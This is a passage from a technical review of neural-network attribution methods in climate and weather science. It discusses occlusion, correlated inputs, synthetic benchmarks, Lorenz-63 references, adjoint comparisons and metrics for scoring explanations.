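Schlegel and Hänsch compared the patch sizes and shapes by eye. Large patches had higher scores because hiding more of the image changes the prediction more. But a large square may cover a narrow river and both its banks, and a single score can't show which of them mattered. Superpixels separated the river from the land better. Small squares also gave detailed maps, but the network has to run once for each square, and covering an image takes 4,096 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 16 of the largest size.

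Plotting each pixel's score against its distance from the water's edge showed how consistent the replacements were. The background average, the random value and the patch from another image gave similar results. Most of the dataset is background, so random replacements usually look like background too. The darkest value gave high positive scores almost everywhere, especially on land. Water usually looks dark on radar, so a dark patch on land adds false water to the image as well as hiding the land. Shuffling the pixels mostly highlighted the boundaries between water and land.

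Some of the maps contradict each other. In images with wide rivers, replacement with the background average gave water positive scores and land negative scores, while shuffling reversed the signs. A scientist would conclude from the first map that the network recognises a flood by the water, and from the second that the water hinders recognition. The two replacements test different things, because the background average removes the water's dark signal, while shuffling keeps the brightness values but destroys their arrangement.

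Schlegel and Hänsch then tested faithfulness on 44 images. They removed patches from highest score to lowest and measured the overlap between predicted and labelled water on a scale from 0 to 1. If the highest-scored patches are the ones the network relies on, the overlap should fall early. For images with wide rivers, it fell to about 0.3 within the first 30 percent of removals with the background-average map, but with the darkest-value map it stayed near 0.8 at first and fell sharply only after about 70 percent of the image was gone.

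No replacement was best for every type of scene. Shuffling did poorly on the wide rivers but well on images with small, scattered patches of water. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect this success was partly a coincidence, because shuffling completely destroys small water bodies and so gives them high scores.

The test favours maps that rank water first, because painting over the water is bound to reduce the overlap with the labelled water. It also requires its own choice of replacement for the areas painted over. When the researchers tried random noise, the network classified the altered areas as water regardless of what had been there, so they replaced water with average background and background with average water.

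On a standardised climate map, a patch of zeros represents average local conditions, so it is a less drastic replacement than the darkest radar value. It can still put a patch of normal ocean in the middle of a marine heatwave, with a sharp edge that didn't occur in the training data. Ham and colleagues found the same regions with smaller patches, which is some evidence that the patch size didn't determine their result. Filling the patch with data from the same region in another year would test whether the choice of replacement did.

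### Correlated grid boxes

Suppose two neighbouring patches of ocean always have equal temperatures, x₁ and x₂, and a network must predict 2x₁. It can learn 2x₁, 2x₂, x₁ + x₂ or 5x₁ − 3x₂, and all four give the same predictions on every map in the data. When both temperatures are 1 and the baseline is zero, the attribution scores are (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3). Each pair correctly describes its own network. A world map has thousands of correlated grid boxes, so a network can divide its reliance among them in countless ways.

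Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, measured how much correlation between inputs affects explanations. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature anomalies with 460 ocean boxes, based on the correlations in observed data. The target was a sum of 460 functions, one per box, so each box's true contribution was known. They strengthened the correlations in eight steps and, at each of the nine resulting levels, trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They repeated this with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million training maps, for a total of 360 networks.

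For each network, they used the gradient, input times gradient and KernelSHAP to explain 100 maps that were not in its training data. They compared the explanations with the true contributions and with the explanations for the other networks.

With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement with the true contributions did not fall as the correlations grew stronger. At first it rose, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But the spread widened, and from the sixth level onwards it widened sharply. At those levels, the same setup produced some explanations very close to the truth and others far from it. With a million training maps, nearly all the explanations were close to the truth at every level. Few climate scientists have that much data, and the Seattle network was trained on fewer than 1,000 maps.

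To find out whether the spread came from the networks or from the explanation methods, Krell and colleagues set random groups of 50 boxes to zero and checked whether the output changed in line with the sum of the boxes' scores. This measure of faithfulness hardly depended on the strength of the correlations. They concluded that the methods still described each network about as well as before, and that the networks had learned different functions.

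Their way of strengthening the correlations makes every pair of boxes in the world more alike, but real correlations tend to be strongest between neighbours. They used only fully connected networks and note that convolutional networks may behave differently.

### What grouping gains and costs

If networks differ mainly in how they spread their reliance among neighbours, adding up the neighbours' scores should remove most of the difference. In the example with two patches, all four pairs of scores add up to 2. Krell and colleagues tested this on four of their ten networks with square blocks of up to 8 by 8 boxes. Agreement with the true contributions rose substantially from single boxes to 2 by 2 blocks, and tended to rise more when correlations were stronger.

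Grouping grid boxes into blocks loses spatial detail. The grid used here had only 18 rows and 32 columns, so a block of 2 by 2 boxes spans about 2,200 kilometres from north to south. On a finer grid, the same block would cover much less ocean and its boxes would still be strongly correlated with those outside it, so 2 by 2 is not a general rule. Grouping can also hide a real contrast, because neighbouring scores of +3 and −3 add up to zero. Grouping neighbours doesn't help with correlations between distant regions, such as the tropical and the North Pacific.

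A scientist can score each box separately and add up the scores within a block, or treat each block as one input from the start. The second way needs far fewer runs. It also avoids hiding one pixel at a time, which rarely changes a prediction noticeably. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) gives this as a reason why grouping is common for images.

Krell and colleagues got nearly the same SHAP scores both ways and took this as further evidence that correlated boxes had not made SHAP less accurate. But the target in their experiment was a sum of separate functions, and the two ways must agree for any network that has learned such a sum, whether or not the boxes are correlated.

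When inputs interact, grouping them before computing Shapley values can give a different result from adding their individual values afterward. For f = x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, each input has a Shapley value of ⅓, so x₁ and x₂ total ⅔. If x₁ and x₂ are treated as one input, the pair's value is ½ because the credit is divided equally between two inputs, the pair and x₃.

FogNet is a convolutional network that forecasts coastal fog from a three-dimensional stack of weather maps. In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) found that explanations of the network depended heavily on how they grouped its inputs, and that relying on a single grouping was misleading. In their later paper, Krell and colleagues add that explanations at different scales could describe the network in completely opposite ways. They recommend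 comparing several groupings, since the scale at which explanations change can reveal the size of the patterns the network has learned.

Choosing region boundaries involves similar compromises. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which deals with images such as brain scans, reports that coarse grids favour diffuse patterns, while fine grids capture local ones but add noise. Regions from an anatomical atlas are the easiest to interpret, but they fix the boundaries in advance.

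Ocean basins would be the obvious equivalent for climate maps. They differ greatly in size, and a large basin can have a large total just because it contains many boxes. Averaging per box makes basins easier to compare, but the averages no longer add up to the prediction.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different inputs

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations across different types of model, using 24 tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Four of the five models were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model. Thackshanaramana kept only the cases in which all five models made the same prediction, ranked the inputs by their SHAP scores, and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of models.

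The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. On the COMPAS data, earlier convictions were the main factor in one tree model's high-risk ratings of defendants, while age was the main factor in logistic regression's.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. A linear model cannot represent interactions between inputs and a tree model can, so we would expect their explanations to differ somewhat. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the study used one version of SHAP for the tree models and another, KernelSHAP, for logistic regression. The two versions can treat absent inputs differently, which matters when inputs are correlated. When the study used LIME for all the models, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from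 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's use of linear approximations, but using a single method may also have contributed.

To rule out chance differences between training runs, Thackshanaramana also trained XGBoost, one of the tree models, with different random seeds on the same data. The explanations had a rank correlation of exactly 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because XGBoost makes no random choices during training with its default settings, so the different seeds probably produced the same model each time.

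The models also counted as agreeing if they gave the same yes-or-no answer, even if one gave that answer a probability of 51 percent and another gave it 99 percent.

The most relevant result for climate science is the comparison of neural networks with each other:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
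| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks disagreed with each other almost as much as models of different types did. Thackshanaramana suggests that networks with different starting weights can learn different solutions, and acknowledges that this complicates the paper's main claim. A climate scientist who retrains a network with the same design may therefore get a different explanation.

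### Telling the network's variation from the method's

A scientist can separate the two by training several networks and explaining each of them with several methods, all with the same baseline and the same input map. Suppose the average score over the North Atlantic comes out as follows, in invented numbers:

| | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | +3 | +2 |
| Network B | −2 | −3 |
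| Network C | +4 | +4 |

The two methods give the same sign for each network, but the sign differs between networks, so a third method would not resolve the conflict. If the two methods gave opposite signs for every network, the difference would come from the methods. Most studies fill in only part of such a table of networks and methods. Labe and Barnes retrained their networks but used only LRP, so they filled in a single column.

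Random error in a method can look like a difference between networks. When Krell and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations per map, the scores changed each time they repeated the calculation on the same network. The scores became stable at 10,000 evaluations.

With LRP, the networks' internal structure can mislead in a similar way. Integrated Gradients depends only on a network's function, so if its scores differ by more than the numerical error, the networks' functions must differ somewhere between the baseline and the input. The difference may lie among unrealistic states, as Higgs and colleagues warn, where it has no practical importance. A direct check is to warm the North Atlantic by a realistic amount on a few real maps and see whether the networks' outputs change differently.

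How to treat a real difference between networks depends on the purpose. Someone investigating why a particular network failed needs that network's own map, however unusual, while someone making a claim about the climate needs a pattern that most equally accurate networks share.

Agreement between networks is useful evidence for such a claim. In the experiments by Krell and colleagues, the more closely the networks' explanations agreed, the closer they tended to be to the true contributions. Thackshanaramana averages the rank correlations between all pairs of models for each case. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same data as the test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

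Networks can also agree for reasons unrelated to the climate. Many researchers train networks with a penalty on large weights, as Mamalakis and colleagues did. If two patches of ocean always have the same temperature, the penalty is lowest when the network splits the weight equally between them. Ten networks may then all give the patches equal scores, even if only one patch affects the weather. Retraining cannot reveal this because the two temperatures never differ in the data. A scientist needs data in which they do differ, for example from a physical climate model that holds one patch's temperature fixed while the other's changes.

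## Testing methods against a known or independent answer

An explanation can be wrong even when different methods or networks agree on it, so a stronger test is to compare it with an answer from another source. Some researchers invent a problem whose answer they know in advance, while others calculate an answer from the equations of a physical system.

### How a synthetic benchmark works

A synthetic benchmark starts with an invented function that gives each input its own separate effect:

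F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C_d(x_d)

The local function Cᵢ depends only on the value in grid box i and is zero when that value is zero. With a baseline of zeros, the contribution of box i is therefore exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). The researchers generate many input maps, calculate F for each one and train a network on the results without giving it the local functions. Then they explain the network's predictions and correlate each explanation map with the map of known contributions. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly.

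Suppose there are only two boxes. Warming in box A raises the output by 2 per degree up to 1 °C, and each further degree lowers it by 1. In box B, each degree of cooling raises the output by 3. If A is 2 °C warmer than normal and B is 1 °C colder, A contributes 2 − 1 = 1 and B contributes 3. A network that had learned this function perfectly would produce these scores:

| Method | Box A | Box B |
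|---|---|---|
| Known contributions | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion or Shapley values, zero baseline | 1 | 3 |
| Input times gradient | −2 | 3 |
| Gradient | −1 | −3 |

Input times gradient gets the sign wrong for box A because the slope changes at 1 °C.

### A benchmark with 458 ocean boxes

In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) built a benchmark of this kind. They generated a million artificial maps of monthly sea-surface temperature anomalies, each with 458 ocean boxes of 10 by 10 degrees. The correlations between boxes matched those in observed data.

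Each local function had six straight segments with random slopes and a bend at zero, so a warm anomaly could have a different effect from a cold one of the same size, as happens with El Niño and La Niña. Neighbouring boxes had similar functions.

The team trained a fully connected network on 900,000 maps and tested it on the other 100,000. The network accounted for slightly more than 99 percent of the variation in the output, compared with 65 percent for linear regression. The team generated so many maps to reach this accuracy because they consider the known contributions a fair reference only if the network closely approximates F.

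Four methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the known contributions: input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP with the z-rule, and occlusion of one box at a time. The gradient and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero.

Even a perfectly accurate gradient map would have scored low on this test. A contribution is roughly a slope times an anomaly, and about half of the anomalies are negative, so the slopes and contributions would have opposite signs in about half of the boxes. The result still shows that reading a gradient map as a map of contributions can mislead. In one test map, the eastern tropical Pacific raised the output even though its gradient was negative.

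In the same test map, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 gave the entire Atlantic positive scores, although the ocean lowered the output. The rule keeps only positive contributions, so one would expect it to leave regions with negative contributions blank. Over all the test maps, its scores matched the absolute size of the contributions better than they matched the positive contributions alone. Mamalakis and colleagues did not see this problem when they applied the rule to a linear model.

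A small network shows how it can arise:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₂)

For positive inputs, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₂) equals x₁ − x₂, so at (3, 1) the output is 2 and x₂ contributes −1. The rule gives no relevance to ReLU(2x₂), because that term is subtracted, and passes all of it to ReLU(x₁ + x₂). That node divides the relevance in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives scores of (1.5, 0.5). The input x₂ appears to have raised the output because it fed an intermediate node that raised it, and a linear model has no such nodes.

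This affects how to read published maps. For example, Labe and Barnes used this type of rule on their decade networks, so some of the regions they highlighted may have counted against the predicted decade.

### Circles, squares and convolutional networks

The same team then tested methods on convolutional networks. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated 65-by-65-pixel images of circles and squares of random size and position. They trained a network on 450,000 images to decide which shape covered more pixels, and it was right for just over 99 percent of another 50,000.

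The known answer is that, compared with a blank image, every pixel in a circle counts equally towards "circles" and every pixel in a square counts equally against it. The team tested several methods that the ocean benchmark did not include. One was a composite form of LRP that uses the z-rule in the final, fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Another version adds a flat rule in the lowest layers, dividing each node's relevance equally among its inputs. PatternAttribution uses the training data to estimate which part of the input carries relevant information and attributes the prediction to that part.

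The table gives the correlations with the known contributions in both benchmarks:

| Method | Ocean boxes | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, LRP with the z-rule | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | About 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion of single boxes | About 0.8 | Not tested |
| DeepSHAP | Not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP with α = 1, β = 0 | 0.58, ignoring sign | 0.1–0.2 |
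| Composite LRP | Not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Composite LRP with flat rule | Not tested | About 0.7 |
| PatternAttribution | Not tested | About 0.4 |

The figures for the ocean boxes are averages over all the test maps, except the 0.58, which comes from one map. The figures for circles and squares come from a few example images, but Mamalakis and colleagues report that across many images, too, composite LRP did best and the alpha-beta rule did worst.

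One of the three ways the methods failed was by producing noisy maps. Some maps were noisy because of the erratic gradients of deep networks, a problem known as gradient shattering. It can also affect Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients. DeepSHAP's maps were somewhat noisy too.

Other methods failed to separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it. The alpha-beta rule gave circles and squares the same sign, although they were evidence for opposite answers, because all its scores take the sign of the output being explained. When the team used it to explain why the network had rejected the answer "squares" for one image, every shape had negative scores, including the squares. PatternAttribution did little better.

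The third failure occurs when inputs have a value of zero. The team subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes had a value of 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to keep every prediction the same. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and every form of LRP without the flat rule then gave the inside of the shapes a score of zero, and most of them highlighted only the outlines. The gradient, DeepSHAP and the composite with the flat rule gave much the same maps as before.

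Integrated Gradients goes wrong because a baseline of zero no longer represents a blank image after the shift. A baseline of −1 everywhere would restore the original scores exactly. With input times gradient, the user would have to shift the data back.

Mamalakis and colleagues also consider a sum of cosines, cos(x₁) + cos(x₂) and so on, with every input at zero. Each term equals 1, but input times gradient gives every input a score of zero, which they consider a distortion. This example is less convincing than the experiment. If the baseline is also zero, the inputs don't differ from it, and zero is the correct score. The terms also aren't unique, because adding 1 to one and subtracting 1 from another leaves the sum unchanged. Requiring every term to be zero at the baseline, as in the ocean benchmark, removes this ambiguity.

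### Counting atmospheric rivers

To see whether the same problems occur with climate data, Mamalakis and colleagues trained a deeper convolutional network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. They used 456 days of output from a physical climate model, in which experts had marked the rivers by hand. They cut each day's map into six segments, which gave 2,370 training examples and 366 test examples. The network took in two wind components and the total water vapour in the air, and classified each segment as having no rivers, one, or two or more. It was right in 62 percent of the test cases.

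This task has no known answer. The experts' labels show where the rivers are, but the network might recognise them from weather elsewhere on the map. The team explained one correct prediction of two or more rivers. The maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the z-rule were too noisy to interpret. Composite LRP and DeepSHAP highlighted the winds around the two marked rivers, and composite LRP with the flat rule gave two patches close to them. The team concluded from this that the network had based its prediction on the rivers.

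The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on choosing the methods whose maps make sense. A noisy gradient map can accurately describe a network whose slopes change from pixel to pixel. Composite LRP produces smooth maps partly because of how it divides relevance in the convolutional layers, and its success with circles and squares does not guarantee that it correctly explains a different, much less accurate network. A more direct test would replace the wind and moisture in one river with ordinary values and check whether the network's count falls from two rivers to one.

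Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every network and recommend using several. The two benchmarks support the first point, because input times gradient was among the best methods for the shallow ocean network but mediocre on the circles and squares benchmark.

### Does the known answer describe the network?

The main objection to synthetic benchmarks is that the known contributions come from the invented function, while an explanation method describes the network, which may reach the same answers differently. For example, a network could correctly compare the areas of circles and squares by measuring their outlines and calculating the areas from them. A faithful map would then highlight the outlines, but it would score lower on the benchmark for leaving the inside of the shapes blank. A method that spreads relevance evenly over each shape would score higher, whether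 or not the network uses every pixel. This might account for some of composite LRP's lead.

A network can be almost perfectly accurate without being close to F, because researchers measure accuracy on maps with the same correlations as the training data, and two quite different functions can be almost equally accurate on such maps. Both benchmark studies make the usual argument that their network must be close to F because it is almost perfectly accurate. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would give the same scores for the network and F if the two matched on every possible input, but accuracy on these maps doesn't show that they do.

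Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂, and the two boxes each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. A network that computes 2x₁ does not use the second box. Its error is x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of 2(1 − 0.98) = 0.04. The true output has a variance of 2(1 + 0.98) = 3.96, so the network accounts for 99 percent of the variation. At (1, 1), the known contributions are (1, 1), but the correct explanation of this network is (2, 0).

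The ocean benchmark shows this problem. On a perfect network, Integrated Gradients and single-box occlusion would match the known contributions exactly, as they did in the example with two boxes. On the actual network they reached only about 0.8, and apart from numerical error in Integrated Gradients, the shortfall must come from the network. So although the network was 99 percent accurate, the known contributions did not accurately describe what it had learned.

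The linear regression is an even clearer case, because input times gradient explains a linear model exactly. Yet its scores for the regression had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the known contributions, because the regression had learned the wrong function. A benchmark score therefore depends on how well the model learned the function, as well as on the explanation method. Using a similar benchmark, Krell and colleagues found that stronger correlations made the problem worse when training data were limited.

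Comparing methods on the same network avoids part of the difficulty, since they are all applied to the same learned function. The large gap between the z-rule and the alpha-beta rule is therefore good evidence of a real difference. A small gap is harder to interpret, because errors in how a method describes the network could happen to bring its explanation closer to the known answer.

Researchers could also build the network by hand. Six ReLU nodes can compute one of the bent local functions exactly, so 2,748 nodes would cover all 458 boxes. The known contributions would then hold for the network too. But a hand-built network would lack the tangled weights that make trained networks hard to explain, so a method might pass this test and still fail in practice.

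The benchmark also can't show which method is better when inputs interact, which is the hardest part of attribution. It uses a sum of separate functions, so no input changes the effect of another, and Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all agree in theory. Adding interactions would make the problem more realistic, but, as with the product x₁x₂, it would no longer have a single known answer.

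### References from the equations of a chaotic system

Higgs and colleagues dealt with this by calculating a separate reference for each family of methods. They used the Lorenz-63 system, whose three variables follow these equations:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy make the variables interact. The system's path, plotted in three dimensions, has two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. Between the lobes, a tiny difference can determine which one the system enters next. The network received the three values and predicted what they would be 0.25 time units later. It accounted for 99.99 percent of the variation in the test data.

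Since the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate how much a small change in each variable would alter each variable in the forecast, without using the network. Let J be one of these slopes. They constructed three references:

- J itself, for comparison with the gradient.
- J times the current value of the input, for comparison with input times gradient and LRP.
- The average of J on a straight line from the baseline to the current state, times the distance the input moves, for comparison with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

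They compared seven methods with these references at 500 states of the system. Each of the three families of methods came closest to the reference designed for it. Apart from the alpha-beta rule, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. An accurate gradient map would therefore look inaccurate if judged against contributions, as happened in the ocean benchmark.

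The signs agreed in 90 to 100 percent of cases with a matching reference and in 65 to 76 percent with a mismatched one. Higgs and colleagues attribute the agreement with a mismatched reference to the Lorenz equations, which they say fix the sign of each slope. This explanation is doubtful because the slope of dy/dt with respect to z is −x, which changes sign when the system moves to the other lobe, and multiplying a slope by a negative input also reverses its sign. Agreement of 65 percent is not much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

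A high score against the matching reference is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The reference for Integrated Gradients uses the same formula as the method itself, but takes the slopes from the equations instead of the network. If the two differ by more than the numerical error, the network's slopes must be wrong, so the comparison tests what the network has learned. It is more of a test of the method for LRP, whose rules depend on the network's layers and have no exact counterpart in the equations.

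The choice of reference can also affect which family a method resembles. When Higgs and colleagues filled in missing inputs for SHAP from real states close to the one they were explaining, instead of from the average state, the pattern of important inputs resembled the gradient's. With a reference this close, SHAP measures the effect of small changes, which is nearly what a sensitivity method does.

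### Good forecasts with the wrong slopes

The explanations tended to match the physics less well in states where the network forecast better. Higgs and colleagues ranked states by how unevenly a small error grows in different directions. The growth is fairly even in the lobes, but one direction dominates in the region between them. As the growth became more uneven, six of the seven methods came closer to their matching references (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 with explanation error), while the network's forecast error rose slightly (0.23).

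Their explanation is that a network can forecast well with the wrong slopes in the lobes, where errors hardly grow, but has to learn the dominant direction in the region between the lobes. Part of the trend may also come from their measure of explanation error, which depends mostly on the largest scores. Where one direction dominates, a network that gets it right will do well on this measure even if its smaller slopes are wrong.

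This further weakens the argument from accuracy. The Lorenz system has only three inputs, the network had plenty of data, and its accuracy was far higher than in the ocean benchmark, yet its slopes were still wrong in some of the states it forecast most accurately. Higgs and colleagues call the system a best case and note that nobody has tested whether operational weather networks have the same problem.

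### Weather networks and physical models

No one has exact equations for the real atmosphere that a computer can solve, but some physical weather models have an adjoint, which calculates how sensitive a forecast is to small changes in its initial conditions. These sensitivities provide an independent reference for a weather network's gradient, though an imperfect one, because the physical model has its own errors.

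Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, compared gradients from SFNO, a global weather network, with sensitivities from a physical model for Xynthia, a storm that hit Europe in 2010. SFNO forecasts six hours at a time, so they ran it six times in a row to get a 36-hour forecast. They then calculated the gradient of the wind energy over the Bay of Biscay with respect to the weather at the start. A 2014 study had calculated the same sensitivities with the adjoint of COAMPS, the physical model.

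The two sets of maps looked very similar. In both, the storm's strength depended most on a narrow filament of moisture inside an atmospheric river west of Portugal. The network also reproduced an S-shaped pattern in the sensitivity to the north–south wind. The network's patterns were smoother, with generally weaker peaks.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then changed the starting weather along the network's gradient, by amounts no larger than typical measurement errors. The network forecast a stronger storm, and when they reversed the change, it forecast a weaker one. The same change made 20 degrees west, where the gradient was weak, had almost no effect on the forecast. These results confirm that the gradient correctly described the network. In the earlier study, the physical model had also produced a stronger storm, with a larger change in air pressure.

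The evidence that the network had learned the physics is weaker. Baño-Medina and colleagues call the comparison purely qualitative, because the two models start from different data, use different grids and represent moisture with different variables. They also found that the network's forecast depended on humidity high in the atmosphere. They know of no physical reason for this and suspect that the network had learned a spurious correlation. The network also relied heavily on geopotential (a measure of the height of pressure surfaces), which COAMPS does not use as a starting variable.

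The single storm could also have been a lucky choice. *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026), a workshop presentation, reports a correlation of 0.7 or more between network and physical-model sensitivities in over 100 cases. Doyle had worked on both Xynthia studies.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, found much less agreement. They asked whether forecasters could use a neural network's gradients to correct a forecast's starting conditions with new observations. They examined GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts weather, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physical model of the large-scale flow with neural networks for processes such as cloud formation. They compared both models' gradients with the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physical model.

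For one point in the jet stream, they calculated how the temperature depended on the weather six hours earlier. Air moves with the wind, so the temperature should depend on conditions upstream, as it did in MPAS-A. In GraphCast, it depended on the earlier temperature only at the point itself. The sensitivity to wind extended upstream, but it was noisy and had an implausible spike at the same point. The sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as strong as in MPAS-A. NeuralGCM had more realistic upstream patterns, probably because of its physical core, but with noise at various heights.

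Tian and colleagues had first checked GraphCast's derivatives. Two ways of calculating the same quantity agreed to 15 digits, and small changes to the input had the predicted effect on the output. The explanation was therefore accurate, and the implausible patterns came from the network. A scientist who judged the gradient method by whether its maps made physical sense would have rejected it, even though it had correctly shown a fault in GraphCast. The researchers published a journal version in 2026, and a summary of that version by Higgs and colleagues gives the same main findings.

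Some of the disagreement may still come from the reference. The adjoint of MPAS-A leaves out convection, radiation and other processes too small for the model's grid. GraphCast learned from data that include their effects, so its stronger response to humidity could be partly real. The COAMPS adjoint included clouds and convection, which made it a fairer reference for moisture. The missing processes are less likely to explain the spike or the lack of upstream temperature sensitivity, since the large-scale flow carries temperature changes downstream even without them.

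The studies also explained different forecast quantities. Baño-Medina and colleagues explained the average wind energy over a large area after 36 hours, while Tian and colleagues explained the temperature at a single point after six hours. Averaging over an area can cancel noise that is obvious at one point. To find out whether the networks differ, researchers would have to explain the same forecasts from SFNO and GraphCast and compare both explanations with the same adjoint.

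Researchers could investigate the dispute about humidity with a simpler test that doesn't need an adjoint. The full version of MPAS-A includes convection, so they could add a little moisture upstream, run the model for six hours and see how much the temperature changes. Hui and colleagues used the same approach when they pushed a physical model towards El Niño.

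## Scoring methods when no correct answer is known

Most climate networks have no invented function or exact equations to check an explanation against. Researchers can still test whether an explanation method has the properties they would want in any good method. Bommer and colleagues did this for the network that dates temperature maps. They tested nine methods for five properties (robustness, faithfulness, complexity, localisation and randomisation) and measured each property in two ways. Most results are averages over 50 maps the network had dated correctly. They also trained a convolutional network for the same task and repeated half of the measurements on it.

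### Putting ten measures on one scale

Some of the ten measures have a best value of 0 and others a best value of 1, and their ranges differ too. Bommer and colleagues converted them all to a skill score, which weather forecasters use to express how far a forecast improves on a simple reference forecast. The reference here is a random explanation map, in which every grid box gets a random number between 0 and 1. If q is the method's result, r the random map's result and p the best possible result, the skill score is

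S = (q − r) / (p − r)

When the score is an error, the best value is 0 and the formula becomes 1 − q/r. If a method has an error of 0.2 and the random map has an error of 0.8, the method's skill is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. When the best value is 1, the formula becomes (q − r)/(1 − r). If a method scores 0.6 and the random map scores 0.2, the method's skill is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, halfway from random to perfect. A negative skill means the method did worse than the random map.

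A skill of 0.9 for robustness is not necessarily a better result than 0.3 for localisation, because the two may differ in how easy it is to score above the random map and in whether any map could reach 1.

### Robustness

A robust method gives similar maps for similar inputs. To test this, Bommer and colleagues added a little noise to a temperature map ten times and explained each noisy copy. One of their two measures, the Local Lipschitz Estimate, is

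q = max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

where Φ(x) is the explanation map for the input x, δ is the noise, and the bars stand for the overall size of a map. The measure takes the largest value among the noisy copies, and lower is better. The other measure, Average Sensitivity, uses the average change and divides it by the size of the input.

On the fully connected network, every method's skill was between 0.85 and 0.93 on both measures. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad were no better than the plain gradient. Bommer and colleagues think this is because natural variability in the climate data makes it hard to choose an effective amount of noise.

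The random reference is also very easy to beat, because it uses a new random map for every noisy copy and so changes as much as possible. A skill of 0.85 means that a method's maps changed 15 percent as much as these unrelated maps did. It doesn't show whether the sign over the North Atlantic would stay the same when noise is added.

A correct explanation can also be unstable. The function f(x) = |x| has a slope of −1 just below zero and +1 just above it. Between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01, the correct gradient changes by 2 while the input changes by 0.02, a ratio of 100. A method that always reported a slope of zero would have a ratio of 0 and a perfect skill of 1, even though it would be wrong on both sides. Higgs and colleagues warn of a similar problem near tipping points in the Earth system, where a small disturbance has a large effect. The explanation should also change quickly between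 the two lobes of the Lorenz system.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures hide part of the input and record what happens to the prediction. ROAD, short for RemOve And Debias, removes the boxes with the highest scores first, from 1 to 50 percent of the map in steps of 1 percent. It fills the gaps with estimates from the surrounding boxes plus some noise. At each step p it calculates

ROAD(p) = maps that keep their predicted decade / all maps

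If the network still predicts the same decade for 20 of 50 maps after 10 percent of the boxes are removed, the value is 0.4. The final score is the area under the curve of these values. A lower score is better because removing the boxes the network relies on should change its predictions early.

The second measure, Faithfulness Correlation, hides a random set S of 40 boxes, repeats this 50 times, and calculates

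q = correlation between (sum of Φᵢ over S) and (f(x) − f(x with S hidden))

Higher is better. A random map has an expected correlation of zero, so the skill is roughly the correlation itself.

All nine methods had positive skill on ROAD, meaning they found influential boxes better than chance. The sensitivity methods had negative values on Faithfulness Correlation. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the z-rule did best across the two measures, with skills of up to 0.6. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 reached at most 0.42. DeepSHAP had a lower Faithfulness Correlation than the leading methods but beat the sensitivity methods.

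These measures favor attribution methods because they compare an explanation with how much the output changes when each input is hidden. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), hiding the first input by setting it to zero lowers the output by 2, and hiding the second lowers it by 3. Input times gradient gives (2, 3), which matches these changes exactly. The gradient is (2, 1), so its correlation with the changes is −1, even though it gives the function's slopes exactly. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness in this sense requires contributions, which sensitivity methods don't provide.

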